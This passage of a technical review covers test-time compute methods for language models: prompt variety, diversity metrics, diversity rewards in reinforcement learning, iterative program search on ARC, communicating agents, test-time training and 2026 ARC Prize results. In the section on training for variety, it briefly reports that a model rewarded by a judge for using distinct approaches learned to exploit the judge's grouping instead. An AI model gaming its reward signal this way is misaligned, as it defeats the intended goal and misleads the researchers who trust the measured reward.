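| HumanEval, 164 programs | 90.9% | 93.3% | 95.1% |

The largest gain, on MMLU-Pro, is the least convincing. Its questions have at most ten options, so 100 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Anything that makes the answers more varied will raise coverage there, whether or not the reasoning improves. The gains on MATH are three and six problems.

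Programming problems give better evidence. On 399 problems from MBPP, the style instructions raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%, or about 31 problems. Coverage was 82.6% with the roles and 81.6% with the nonsense poem. Some instructions may just be better prompts, which would raise coverage even without variety. But in another test, on HumanEval, Wang and colleagues found that reusing one idea for every try did noticeably worse than using 50 or 100 different ideas. That difference is hard to explain except by variety.

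A temperature of 0.6 is also low for a hundred samples, so plain sampling might have done better at a higher one. When the researchers tried temperatures up to 1.4 on HumanEval, the best result with instructions still beat the best result without them, but only by 2.6%.

The added text had to be relevant to the question without repeating it. In one experiment, the researchers inserted five kinds of text into the prompts, from baking tips to an exact copy of the question. Ideas for solving the question worked best. Baking tips made the prompts differ but didn't help, and repeating the question barely changed what the model did.

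Stronger models gained less. With its own ideas, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from 90.9% to 95.7% on HumanEval, while the 72-billion version stayed at 96.3%. Ideas from four models raised the larger version to 98.2%. That is only three more problems, but the model had only six left to solve, so a much larger gain wasn't possible on this benchmark.

Nearly all these gains are in coverage. When a majority vote chose the answer on MATH, varied prompts brought no consistent improvement. The researchers report that the gains persist when a model judges the answers, but their scoring was lenient. On MATH, the judge kept ten answers and succeeded if any was right. On HumanEval, a program counted as correct if it passed at least one of ten tests that the model had written. Neither score measures how often a single submitted answer would be right.

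### Different wording or a different method?

Wang and colleagues measured variety by comparing the answers' words, characters and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Sets of answers that varied more by these measures usually had higher coverage. But two solutions can look different and still use the same method.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested such measures against human judgement. They took 80 pairs of correct solutions to MATH problems and asked people with engineering degrees whether both solutions in each pair used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two people judged each pair and agreed 80% of the time.

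The common measures often failed this test because correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text, such as the restated question, which hides differences in method. The measures are also very sensitive to wording. After light rewriting, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, pairs of solutions with the same approach typically scored as further apart than unedited pairs with different approaches.

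To work at a larger scale, the researchers used GPT-5.2 to group solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both people agreed. Checked against these groupings, the common measures usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

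### Equal quality, more approaches

Varied prompts usually change the quality of the answers as well as their variety. Lee and colleagues separated the two with a controlled experiment:

1. GPT-5.2 wrote four approaches to each problem. The researchers kept those that led a small model, Qwen3-4B, to the right answer and that a judge confirmed were distinct. They used the 469 problems with at least three such approaches.
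2. A solver model wrote several solutions following each approach.
3. The researchers built candidate sets of equal size. One set might take all its solutions from a single approach, while another took equal numbers from two or more.

They chose the approaches for each set at random, so the average quality of solutions does not depend on how many approaches a set covers. With three solver models, sets with more approaches scored higher on coverage, majority vote and best-of-n.

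The gain in coverage follows from arithmetic, because mixing approaches with different success rates must raise expected coverage if average quality is fixed. The gains for voting and best-of-n are more informative because they aren't guaranteed. They fit the idea that solutions using different methods go wrong in different ways, so their wrong answers are less likely to agree.

This is the clearest evidence that varying the attempts helps even without a perfect verifier, but it only shows what a model could achieve when given good approaches. A much stronger model supplied them, and the researchers had already removed those that failed. When they fine-tuned a model to look for several approaches, accuracy rose mainly on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives.

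### Can training produce this variety?

Lee and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, adding rewards for variety to the usual reward for correct answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, with accuracy measured on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The last column gives the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions per problem, as grouped by GPT-5.2, on a separate set of MATH problems.

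| Reward | Right in one try | Right at least once in 32 | Approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| Plus varied wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
| Plus different equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| Plus different approaches, by a judge model | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 |

Rewarding varied wording kept the wording varied, but the number of approaches fell further than it did without the reward. About 81% of the late increase in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach in different words.

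The last row shows an attempt to reward different approaches directly. During training, a second model, Qwen3.5, grouped the correct solutions by approach, and each solution in a group of size n earned an extra 1/√n. Eight solutions would earn a total of 2.8 extra if they were all in one group, or 5.7 if they were in four groups of two. The trained model learned to exploit Qwen3.5's grouping instead of using more approaches. The number of approaches fell by 18% by Qwen3.5's count and by 38% by GPT-5.2's. Two other versions of the reward also left fewer approaches than training for correctness alone.

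All the trained models nevertheless had higher coverage with 32 tries than the untrained one. The model with the fewest approaches in the table also had slightly higher coverage than the one trained only for correctness. The number of approaches and coverage were measured on different problems, and the differences between trained models are small. Still, the number of approaches can't have been the main limit on coverage here. A model can gain more coverage by carrying out one approach more reliably than it loses by dropping another.

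Training could instead reward coverage itself (pass@k), by giving credit whenever at least one of k tries is right. If p is the chance that a single try is right, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 32, a small rise in p increases coverage by about 23 times that rise when p is 1%, but by only 0.03 times that rise when p is 20%. The reward would therefore favour rare successes, which ordinary training tends to neglect. But the model would still learn nothing from a group of tries that contains no right answer. None of the rewards in the table works this way, so those results don't show whether training for coverage would succeed.

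### Altered inputs and the model's confidence

Another way to get variety is to change the input slightly and use greedy decoding each time. On ARC, rotating and recolouring the puzzle helped a great deal. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, tried this with small models that answer questions about images. They blurred, rotated or otherwise distorted the image, and added typos to the question or deleted words from it. They repeated the original question after each altered one.

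They argue that altered inputs should beat a higher temperature because the model's confidence is a better guide to which answer is right. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that candidates vary in quality with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that their scores have a correlation ρ with quality.
2. If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution, a candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected quality of m + ρσz.
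3. The best score among N candidates is on average k standard deviations above the mean, where k is about 1.4 for 8 candidates and 2.3 for 64. Choosing the top score therefore gives an expected quality of

m + ρ × σ × k.

The gain from selection depends on the spread of quality (σ) multiplied by the correlation (ρ). Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and that temperature sampling has σ = 20 and ρ = 0.2, while altered inputs have σ = 12 and ρ = 0.5. With eight candidates, selection adds 5.7 points for temperature sampling and 8.5 for altered inputs, even though altered inputs produce less variation in quality. Under this formula, going from 8 to 64 candidates raises the gain by only about 65%. The formula can't account for rare, badly overrated answers, which make best-of-n get worse as n grows.

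Kaya and colleagues call the product ρσ "provably larger" for altered inputs, but their argument includes neither a proof nor measured correlations. Their results allow a rough test. They took eight candidates per question from SmolVLM2, a 2.2-billion-parameter model, and averaged the scores over nine benchmarks. A single greedy answer scored 43.8.

| How the answer is chosen | Temperature samples | Altered inputs |
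|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 36.4 | 40.9 |
| The model picks one | 42.8 | 44.6 |
| The model combines them | 43.9 | 46.8 |
| Highest log-probability | 41.0 | 38.9 |

Altered inputs did better in three of the four rows. The exception is the row that scores answers by the model's own confidence, which is the case the argument is about. The losses in that row came from three benchmarks that require reading text or charts, where results fell by 8 to 11 points. The model may confidently misread distorted images, but the results don't show this directly.

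The best method, at 47.9, averages the probabilities from all eight altered inputs at each token and picks the most probable token, rather than choosing between complete answers. About two thirds of its gain over a single greedy answer comes from three benchmarks where the model had scored 9.1 or less, including two where it had scored zero. A score of zero on ordinary questions about images suggests that the model answered in the wrong format, so the altered prompts may have changed the format of its answers more than its understanding.

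The average score peaked at 16 altered inputs and declined with more. Leaving out the repeated original question lowered the average from 48.3 to 45.1, which fits Wang and colleagues' condition that a change must not damage the answers.

### Picking a spread-out set

All these methods draw each answer independently of the others. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a method that chooses a whole set together. It draws a large pool of answers, turns each into an embedding, and picks a set at random using a determinantal point process, which favours sets whose answers are probable and whose embeddings point in different directions.

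A pair of equally probable answers has weight 1 − s², where s is the similarity of their embeddings. A pair with similarity 0.95 has weight 0.10, and a pair with similarity 0.5 has weight 0.75, so the method picks the second pair nearly eight times as often. Two identical answers have weight zero. For larger sets, the weight is the squared volume of the shape the embeddings span, and the method gives more probable answers longer embeddings.

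On GSM8K, this made sets of ten solutions look much more varied but didn't raise coverage. Sets from ordinary sampling at its best temperature included a right answer 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for both versions of the new method. The strongest preference for variety reduced the share of individual solutions that were correct from 68% to 50%. The embeddings separated right from wrong reasoning only weakly. Lee and colleagues' findings suggest another reason coverage didn't rise, which is that embeddings respond to wording as well as method.

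The method was more useful where a question had several right answers. One test used ambiguous requests to a database, such as "employees with managers in the NYC office", where either the employees or the managers might be in New York. Given three queries per request, the method found more of the valid readings than a standard clustering method, at similar accuracy. But the pools of generated queries contained at most 42% of the valid readings, and the chosen sets kept only about half of those.

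### Is the right answer missing or unrecognised?

Bay and Yearick write that the bottleneck is "recognizing a right answer, not generating one". Wang and colleagues start from the opposite view, that samples from one prompt cluster around similar answers and never reach the right one. The table sorts the problems from earlier experiments by outcome to show how often each failure happens.

| Experiment | Solved | Right answer present but not submitted | Right answer missing |
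|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, small Llama model, vote over 256 samples | 45% | 43% | 12% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Franzen and colleagues, 9% search | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| Harder ARC-style puzzles, Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, Land | 77% | 10% | 13% |

Failing to recognize correct answers was the larger problem on the mathematics questions, while failing to generate them was the larger problem in all three ARC experiments. Neither finding holds in general. The ARC systems used stronger selectors than a plain vote, and most produced far fewer candidates, both of which lower the figures in the middle column.

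The division between missing and unrecognised answers also depends on how many samples the model draws. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples in their MATH experiment, almost all the missing correct answers appeared but went unrecognised. A method that adds variety may produce these answers with fewer samples. That helps someone who has a test suite or a proof checker to identify them, but barely helps someone who relies on a vote.

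But variety can also help in picking out the right answer, which wins a vote more easily when the wrong answers differ from one another. Bay and Yearick list varied prompts and mixed models among the ways to spend computing power, but say that nobody had yet shown whether these raise the level at which voting stops improving.

Bay and Yearick proposed a test and left it to later work. It would draw at least 256 answers to each of at least 200 problems, varying the temperature, the cutoff for improbable tokens and the variety of prompts. For each setting, researchers would measure the effective number of answers and the accuracy at which the vote levels off. Bay and Yearick predict that the vote will level off at a higher accuracy in settings where the effective number of answers is larger. If that accuracy is the same across settings, spreading the answers doesn't raise the limit.

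Their prediction doesn't follow from their own theorem, which only equates the final accuracy with the share of problems where the right answer is the most common. Spreading the answers need not change which one is most common. If temperature acted on whole final answers, it would raise every probability to the same power. Their order would stay the same, and so would the winner of the vote. In practice temperature acts on tokens, so the right answer can move up or down in the ranking. The test should therefore also record how the right answer's share of the samples changes compared with that of the most common wrong answer.

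A second experiment could extend Lee and colleagues' design by building plain and varied candidate sets with equal average accuracy, using only approaches that the model itself generated. Researchers would then use a vote, a ranker and a perfect verifier to select an answer from each set. If variety helps only with the perfect verifier, the vote and the ranker are failing to recognize the correct answers that variety adds. If it helps with all three, variety is useful even when the answers can't be checked.

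Researchers could also take problems where every sample is wrong, add one correct solution to the samples, and measure how often the selector submits it. If it rarely does, producing more right answers won't help until the selector improves. The added solution would have to resemble the model's own writing, because the selector might otherwise pick or reject it for its style.

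## When do attempts that build on one another beat independent ones?

Varied prompts make independent attempts differ, but none can build on another. If one program reproduces only two of a puzzle's three examples, the next is still written from scratch and may repeat the mistake that made the first fail on the third example.

Independent attempts are most wasteful on problems with several steps. Suppose a solution needs three steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, so a hundred independent attempts include a success only 9.5% of the time. If software can recognise a correct step, each new try can start from the last correct step. A hundred tries at single steps then need only three successes, which happens 99.8% of the time.

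The advantage disappears if the software can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If half of the steps it accepts at each of the first two stages are dead ends, and it never backtracks, its chance of success can't exceed 25%, compared with 63% for a thousand independent attempts.

Snell and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of repeated sampling and self-correction, in which the model revises its own earlier answer. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), they studied how both methods scale and proposed a strategy for making the best use of a given amount of computing power. Test-time compute still has no general scaling law, according to the survey, partly because results depend on how difficult the questions are and how accurate the feedback is.

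Since then, revision has worked well where software can run the attempts and show the model what went wrong. On ARC, for example, Greenblatt and Pourcel et al. both gained more from having the model repair programs than from having it write extra ones.

Some newer systems let a model decide when to start afresh and when to build on earlier work. In *ODSA*, Meng and Zhang (2026) give an "orchestrator" model three options: request a new independent solution, request a better one built by comparing existing solutions, or accept an answer and have it verified. Compared with generating a single answer, this raised the accuracy of three models by 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and by 0.6 to 14.0 points on programming problems. These gains don't show that building on earlier attempts beats using the same computation for independent ones, because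 the baseline was only one answer.

### Breeding programs, then rules in English

Jeremy Berman made revision the main search method in an ARC system from December 2024, which *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes. The system borrows from genetic algorithms, which repeatedly select the best candidates and make new ones from them:

1. Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes a first generation of Python programs.
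2. Software runs each program on the example inputs and counts how many output grids it reproduces exactly. For the grids it gets wrong, a secondary score counts the correct cells.
3. The best programs become "parents", and the model writes revised versions of them.
4. The cycle repeats for up to four generations, or until a program reproduces every example. The system submits the answers of the two best programs.

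The secondary score lets the search reward partial success, but it can mislead. If the right rule draws a vertical line of ten cells on a 20 × 20 grid, a program that changes nothing gets 390 cells right. A program that draws the line one column to the right of where it belongs gets only 380, because ten cells are missing and ten are extra. The second program is much closer to the rule, but it ranks lower.

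Selecting only the top scorers can also eliminate useful variety. Berman gives the example of a task where 30 programs solve the first two examples and a single program solves the third. If only the ten best become parents, the program that solves the third example is lost. The system therefore runs a second track that puts several parents into one prompt, including at least one that solves each example, if such a program exists. These prompts are longer and cost more, and Berman notes that models attend less closely to long contexts, so the system also keeps the single-parent track.

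Berman compared one large generation of programs with several smaller ones on 60 training tasks. A single generation of 200 programs solved 42 tasks, while four generations of 50 solved 45. Of those 45 solutions, 26 came from the first generation and 19 from revisions in later ones. If the first 50 programs in the single large generation also solved about 26 tasks, the other 150 added about 16, so 150 revisions solved only about three more tasks than 150 fresh attempts.

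A difference of three tasks is weak evidence. Even if the four generations solved everything the single generation did plus three more, a split that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. The kind of task that benefited is more informative. On several of them, the single generation had produced many programs whose output was only one or two cells away from the right grid, so a revision had little to fix.

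The system scored 53.6% on ARC Prize's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-1, compared with 43% for Greenblatt's method. It also used a different model, so the search method may not account for the whole difference.

About ten months later, Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, replaced the programs with rules in plain English. Berman had found that many ARC-AGI-2 transformations were too complex to express neatly in Python and led to unwieldy, brittle code. The new system used xAI's Grok-4 and made at most 40 candidates per task:

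- Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions.
- Other runs of the model apply each set to the example inputs, and software scores the resulting grids by how many are right, with partial credit for correct cells.
- If none is perfect, the model revises each of the best five separately. It sees the grids they produced, the right grids and a map of the differences.
- If there is still no perfect set, the model sees the best five together and writes five new ones that try to combine their strengths.

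This design can express rules that are awkward to program, but its check is less reliable because a model can misapply a correct instruction. If the model applies the right rule correctly to 90% of grids, that rule gets a perfect score on three examples only 73% of the time.

The second system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%. Berman changed both the model and the language of the rules, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered more. Others also had trouble with Python on the harder tasks at the time. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that, after about three months of writing programs for ARC-AGI-2, the approach scored 1.67% on the semi-private tasks.

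By the end of 2025, the best refinement system that ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2, built by the company Poetiq, scored 54% at $30 per task. The best commercial model on its own scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. Poetiq's system used a different model and cost about fourteen times as much, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from refinement.

A model can also revise a grid directly. In the 2025 contest, the ARChitects fine-tuned a model that starts with all cells hidden and fills them in, then let it repeatedly improve its own guess. Unlike a model that writes cell by cell, it can change an early cell later. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the system came second with 16.53%, behind NVARC, which built on the ARChitects' 2024 design.

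### Agents that share a directory

Berman's software selects which earlier attempts the model sees. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested a looser arrangement, in which several identical agents work in parallel and read one another's notes. The agents have no assigned roles, and no central program directs them.

The agents share a directory with a message log, a record of failed ideas and a table of scores. Each agent must claim an approach that no other agent has claimed and post its findings in enough detail for the others to reproduce them. It may adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and must then keep at least one meaningful variation of its own. These instructions are meant to keep the whole team from settling on one idea too early.

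The main test was ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games instead of static puzzles. An agent gets no instructions and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, so an agent can tell when it has made progress. Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 25 public games, with 64 independent trials per game and 20 trials for each team size. They counted a game as solved if any agent in the group cleared every level.

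| Agents | Sharing a directory | Same number, independent | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

According to the paper's abstract, k communicating agents match 4k independent ones, and the advantage grows with k. Three agents match 4.3 times as many independent ones, and five match 6.6 times as many.

Those multiples are much less certain than they look. The published rates imply that the 64 independent trials succeeded six times on one game, once each on two others and never on the remaining 22. The figure of 33 agents depends heavily on the two single successes. Without them, even 64 independent agents would have solved only 4% of the games, so no number of agents in the experiment could have matched the team of five. If the trials had succeeded twice on each of those two games instead of once, about 21 agents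 would have been enough.

The game LP85 gives stronger evidence that communication helped. No independent agent solved it in 64 trials, while the team of five solved it in 65% of its trials. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate consistent with 64 failures, at least one of five independent agents would solve the game only 21% of the time. Across all 25 games, the team got further than the best of five independent agents on 18 and less far on seven, but in each of those seven it trailed by less than one level on average.

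Extra work alone does not seem to explain the team's advantage. By the end, the team had produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching its score with independent agents would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three used and 4.9 times as many as the team of five. A single agent given five times the usual number of game actions did not catch up either. It finished LP85, one of the two games used for this test, in at most 10% of trials and never finished the other. Communication had helped in both games, so this test may overstate the team's advantage.

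A packing problem shows how partial successes can combine. The agents had to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent tried placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first one's message and made it fast enough for a more thorough search. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. The resulting program filled 94.5% of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 independent agents. There were 20 teams of three, so both sides had 60 agents, but these figures are from the best runs and don't show how well a typical team did.

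Independent agents did better or equally well in two situations:

- **Little computing power.** On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, because a team spends its early effort on coordination. When five agents had to share the action budget of one, they did worse than a single agent with the whole budget.
- **No clear measure of progress.** On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks on a computer's command line, two communicating agents beat one agent but not two independent ones. Park and colleagues suggest that the available feedback didn't reliably show which partial solution was better.

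The lack of a reliable measure may also explain why earlier experiments with models debating one another often failed. Park and colleagues cite work in which agents gave in to a wrong majority or compromised between expert and non-expert judgements. Sharing results spreads good ideas when agents can check them, but otherwise it can spread mistakes and remove the variety that would have helped a vote.

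### Why can training on the attempts backfire?

A system can also pass on what it learns through test-time training, which changes the model itself, so each attempt can influence later ones without appearing in the prompt. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) compared this with plain best-of-n on GPU kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Software can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how much faster it runs than a standard version.

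Best-of-n and test-time training both started from GPT-OSS-120B, which had already been trained on 80 other kernel tasks. Each method had 320 samples for five new tasks. Best-of-n drew 64 per task and kept the fastest correct kernel. Test-time training drew 32 per task, adjusted the model to make the successful ones more probable, and repeated this for one to five steps. Barnes then used the version of the model from the best step.

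On these five tasks, 53.3% of the kernels sampled from the original model were correct and faster than the standard version, compared with 30.6% after test-time training. Best-of-n found at least one such kernel for every task, usually within 16 samples.

Barnes calls the cause "over-sharpening". Training makes whatever succeeded early more likely, usually a mediocre kernel, and makes rarer, faster kernels less likely. The model learns nothing from solutions too rare to appear in its samples, as also happens in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Barnes also found that the model tended to assign low probability to the fastest kernels. Choosing the least probable correct sample gave a kernel faster than the standard version 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the most probable.

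This is weak evidence against test-time training in general. The selection result comes from five tasks with two runs each, and the difference in speed was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract also compares the 30.6% with a 90% success rate for best-of-n on a larger set of 20 tasks, but the 90% is the share of tasks with at least one success in 64 samples, while the 30.6% is a share of individual samples. The fair comparison is between 30.6% and 53.3%. That gap is still puzzling, because Barnes's procedure can choose the untrained model, so the version it chooses should not score far below that model. The 30.6% and the 53.3% may come from different measurements.

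A different training goal might avoid the loss of variety. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single scientific problem to find one excellent solution rather than raise the average. Barnes reports that their method takes about 50 steps and costs a few hundred dollars per problem, and suggests longer training may suit problems where success is rarer.

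On ARC, test-time training more than doubled the share of tasks solved in Franzen and colleagues' tests. It differs from the kernel experiment mainly in where the training material comes from. In the kernel experiment, the model learned from its own samples, so training could only strengthen something it already did. An ARC task comes with a few correct answers that the model didn't write. Software can hide the output of one example, train the model to produce it from the remaining pairs, and repeat this with rotated and recoloured copies. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, credit Akyürek and colleagues with showing that this kind of training improves accuracy.

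Concentrating the model's probability also does less harm on ARC. A grid is either right or wrong, so once the model favours the right grid, none of the less probable ones can be better. The strongest direct-output systems also get much of their variety from altered copies of the puzzle, which still works after training. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues say that these copies widen the range of hypotheses, and that training complements them by sharpening the model's reasoning about the task. But if a wrong rule fits all the examples, as in Moghe and Chin's border task, training on them can't correct the mistake and may make the model more confident in it.

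### Where ARC stands after the 2026 prize

Systems that write and test programs have since done very well on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. In this system, independent agents write programs and test them in separate workspaces, and then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids. The system keeps the attempts separate at first, when sharing could make them all alike, and combines them only near the end.

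Nguyen and Trinh's system competed in the same contest as three others. All four had to run offline on four modest graphics cards within twelve hours. The first three scores below are for the 120 semi-private tasks, and the last, Frieder's, is from the public leaderboard.

| Model | How the system answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B grid model | Trains on each task, then writes grids directly | 33.06% |
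| Qwen3.8-27B | Reasons and answers, then writes a program that software checks on the examples | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Reasons with a tool that checks programs | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Frieder) | Several agents write and test programs, and a refiner revises the outputs | 87.22% |

The entries in the last two rows start from the same open model, so most of the 30-point difference must come from how the entrants adapted and used it. The agents and the refiner don't account for all of it, because Frieder also compressed the model differently and trained some versions with reinforcement learning, and credits the result to many complementary choices. How much the refiner adds to independent agents alone is still unknown. Agents with a stronger model now write successful programs for ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so Python itself can't have been the main obstacle, although it seemed to be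 in 2025.

The time limit also restricts how many attempts a system can make. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that the 27-billion-parameter model can write about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test inputs. That is enough for one long attempt per input but not two, so they started a long attempt at every input before giving any input a second one. When the program written after an answer reproduced the examples, it supplied a second guess that was usually reliable. This procedure and fine-tuning together raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from the procedure.

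Evolving programs can help even without a language model. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built an evolutionary program search with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Combined with the 2025 winner's grid model, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% for that grid model alone. Scores typically vary by about two points between runs of the same system, so the gain from combining them could be partly luck.

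Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored even higher, with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Four teams passed ARC Prize's 85% target. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Neither report describes Chen's method, so they don't show whether the winning system writes programs or grids. According to Faisal, the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can test what each part contributes.

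Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games depend heavily on how much a model can carry over from its earlier moves. ARC Prize's standard test software lets a model choose which notes to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this software in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 70.3%. With an adapter that also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with its own adapter. These gains come from memory within one attempt rather than from sharing between attempts, and the adapters may also differ from the standard software in other ways.
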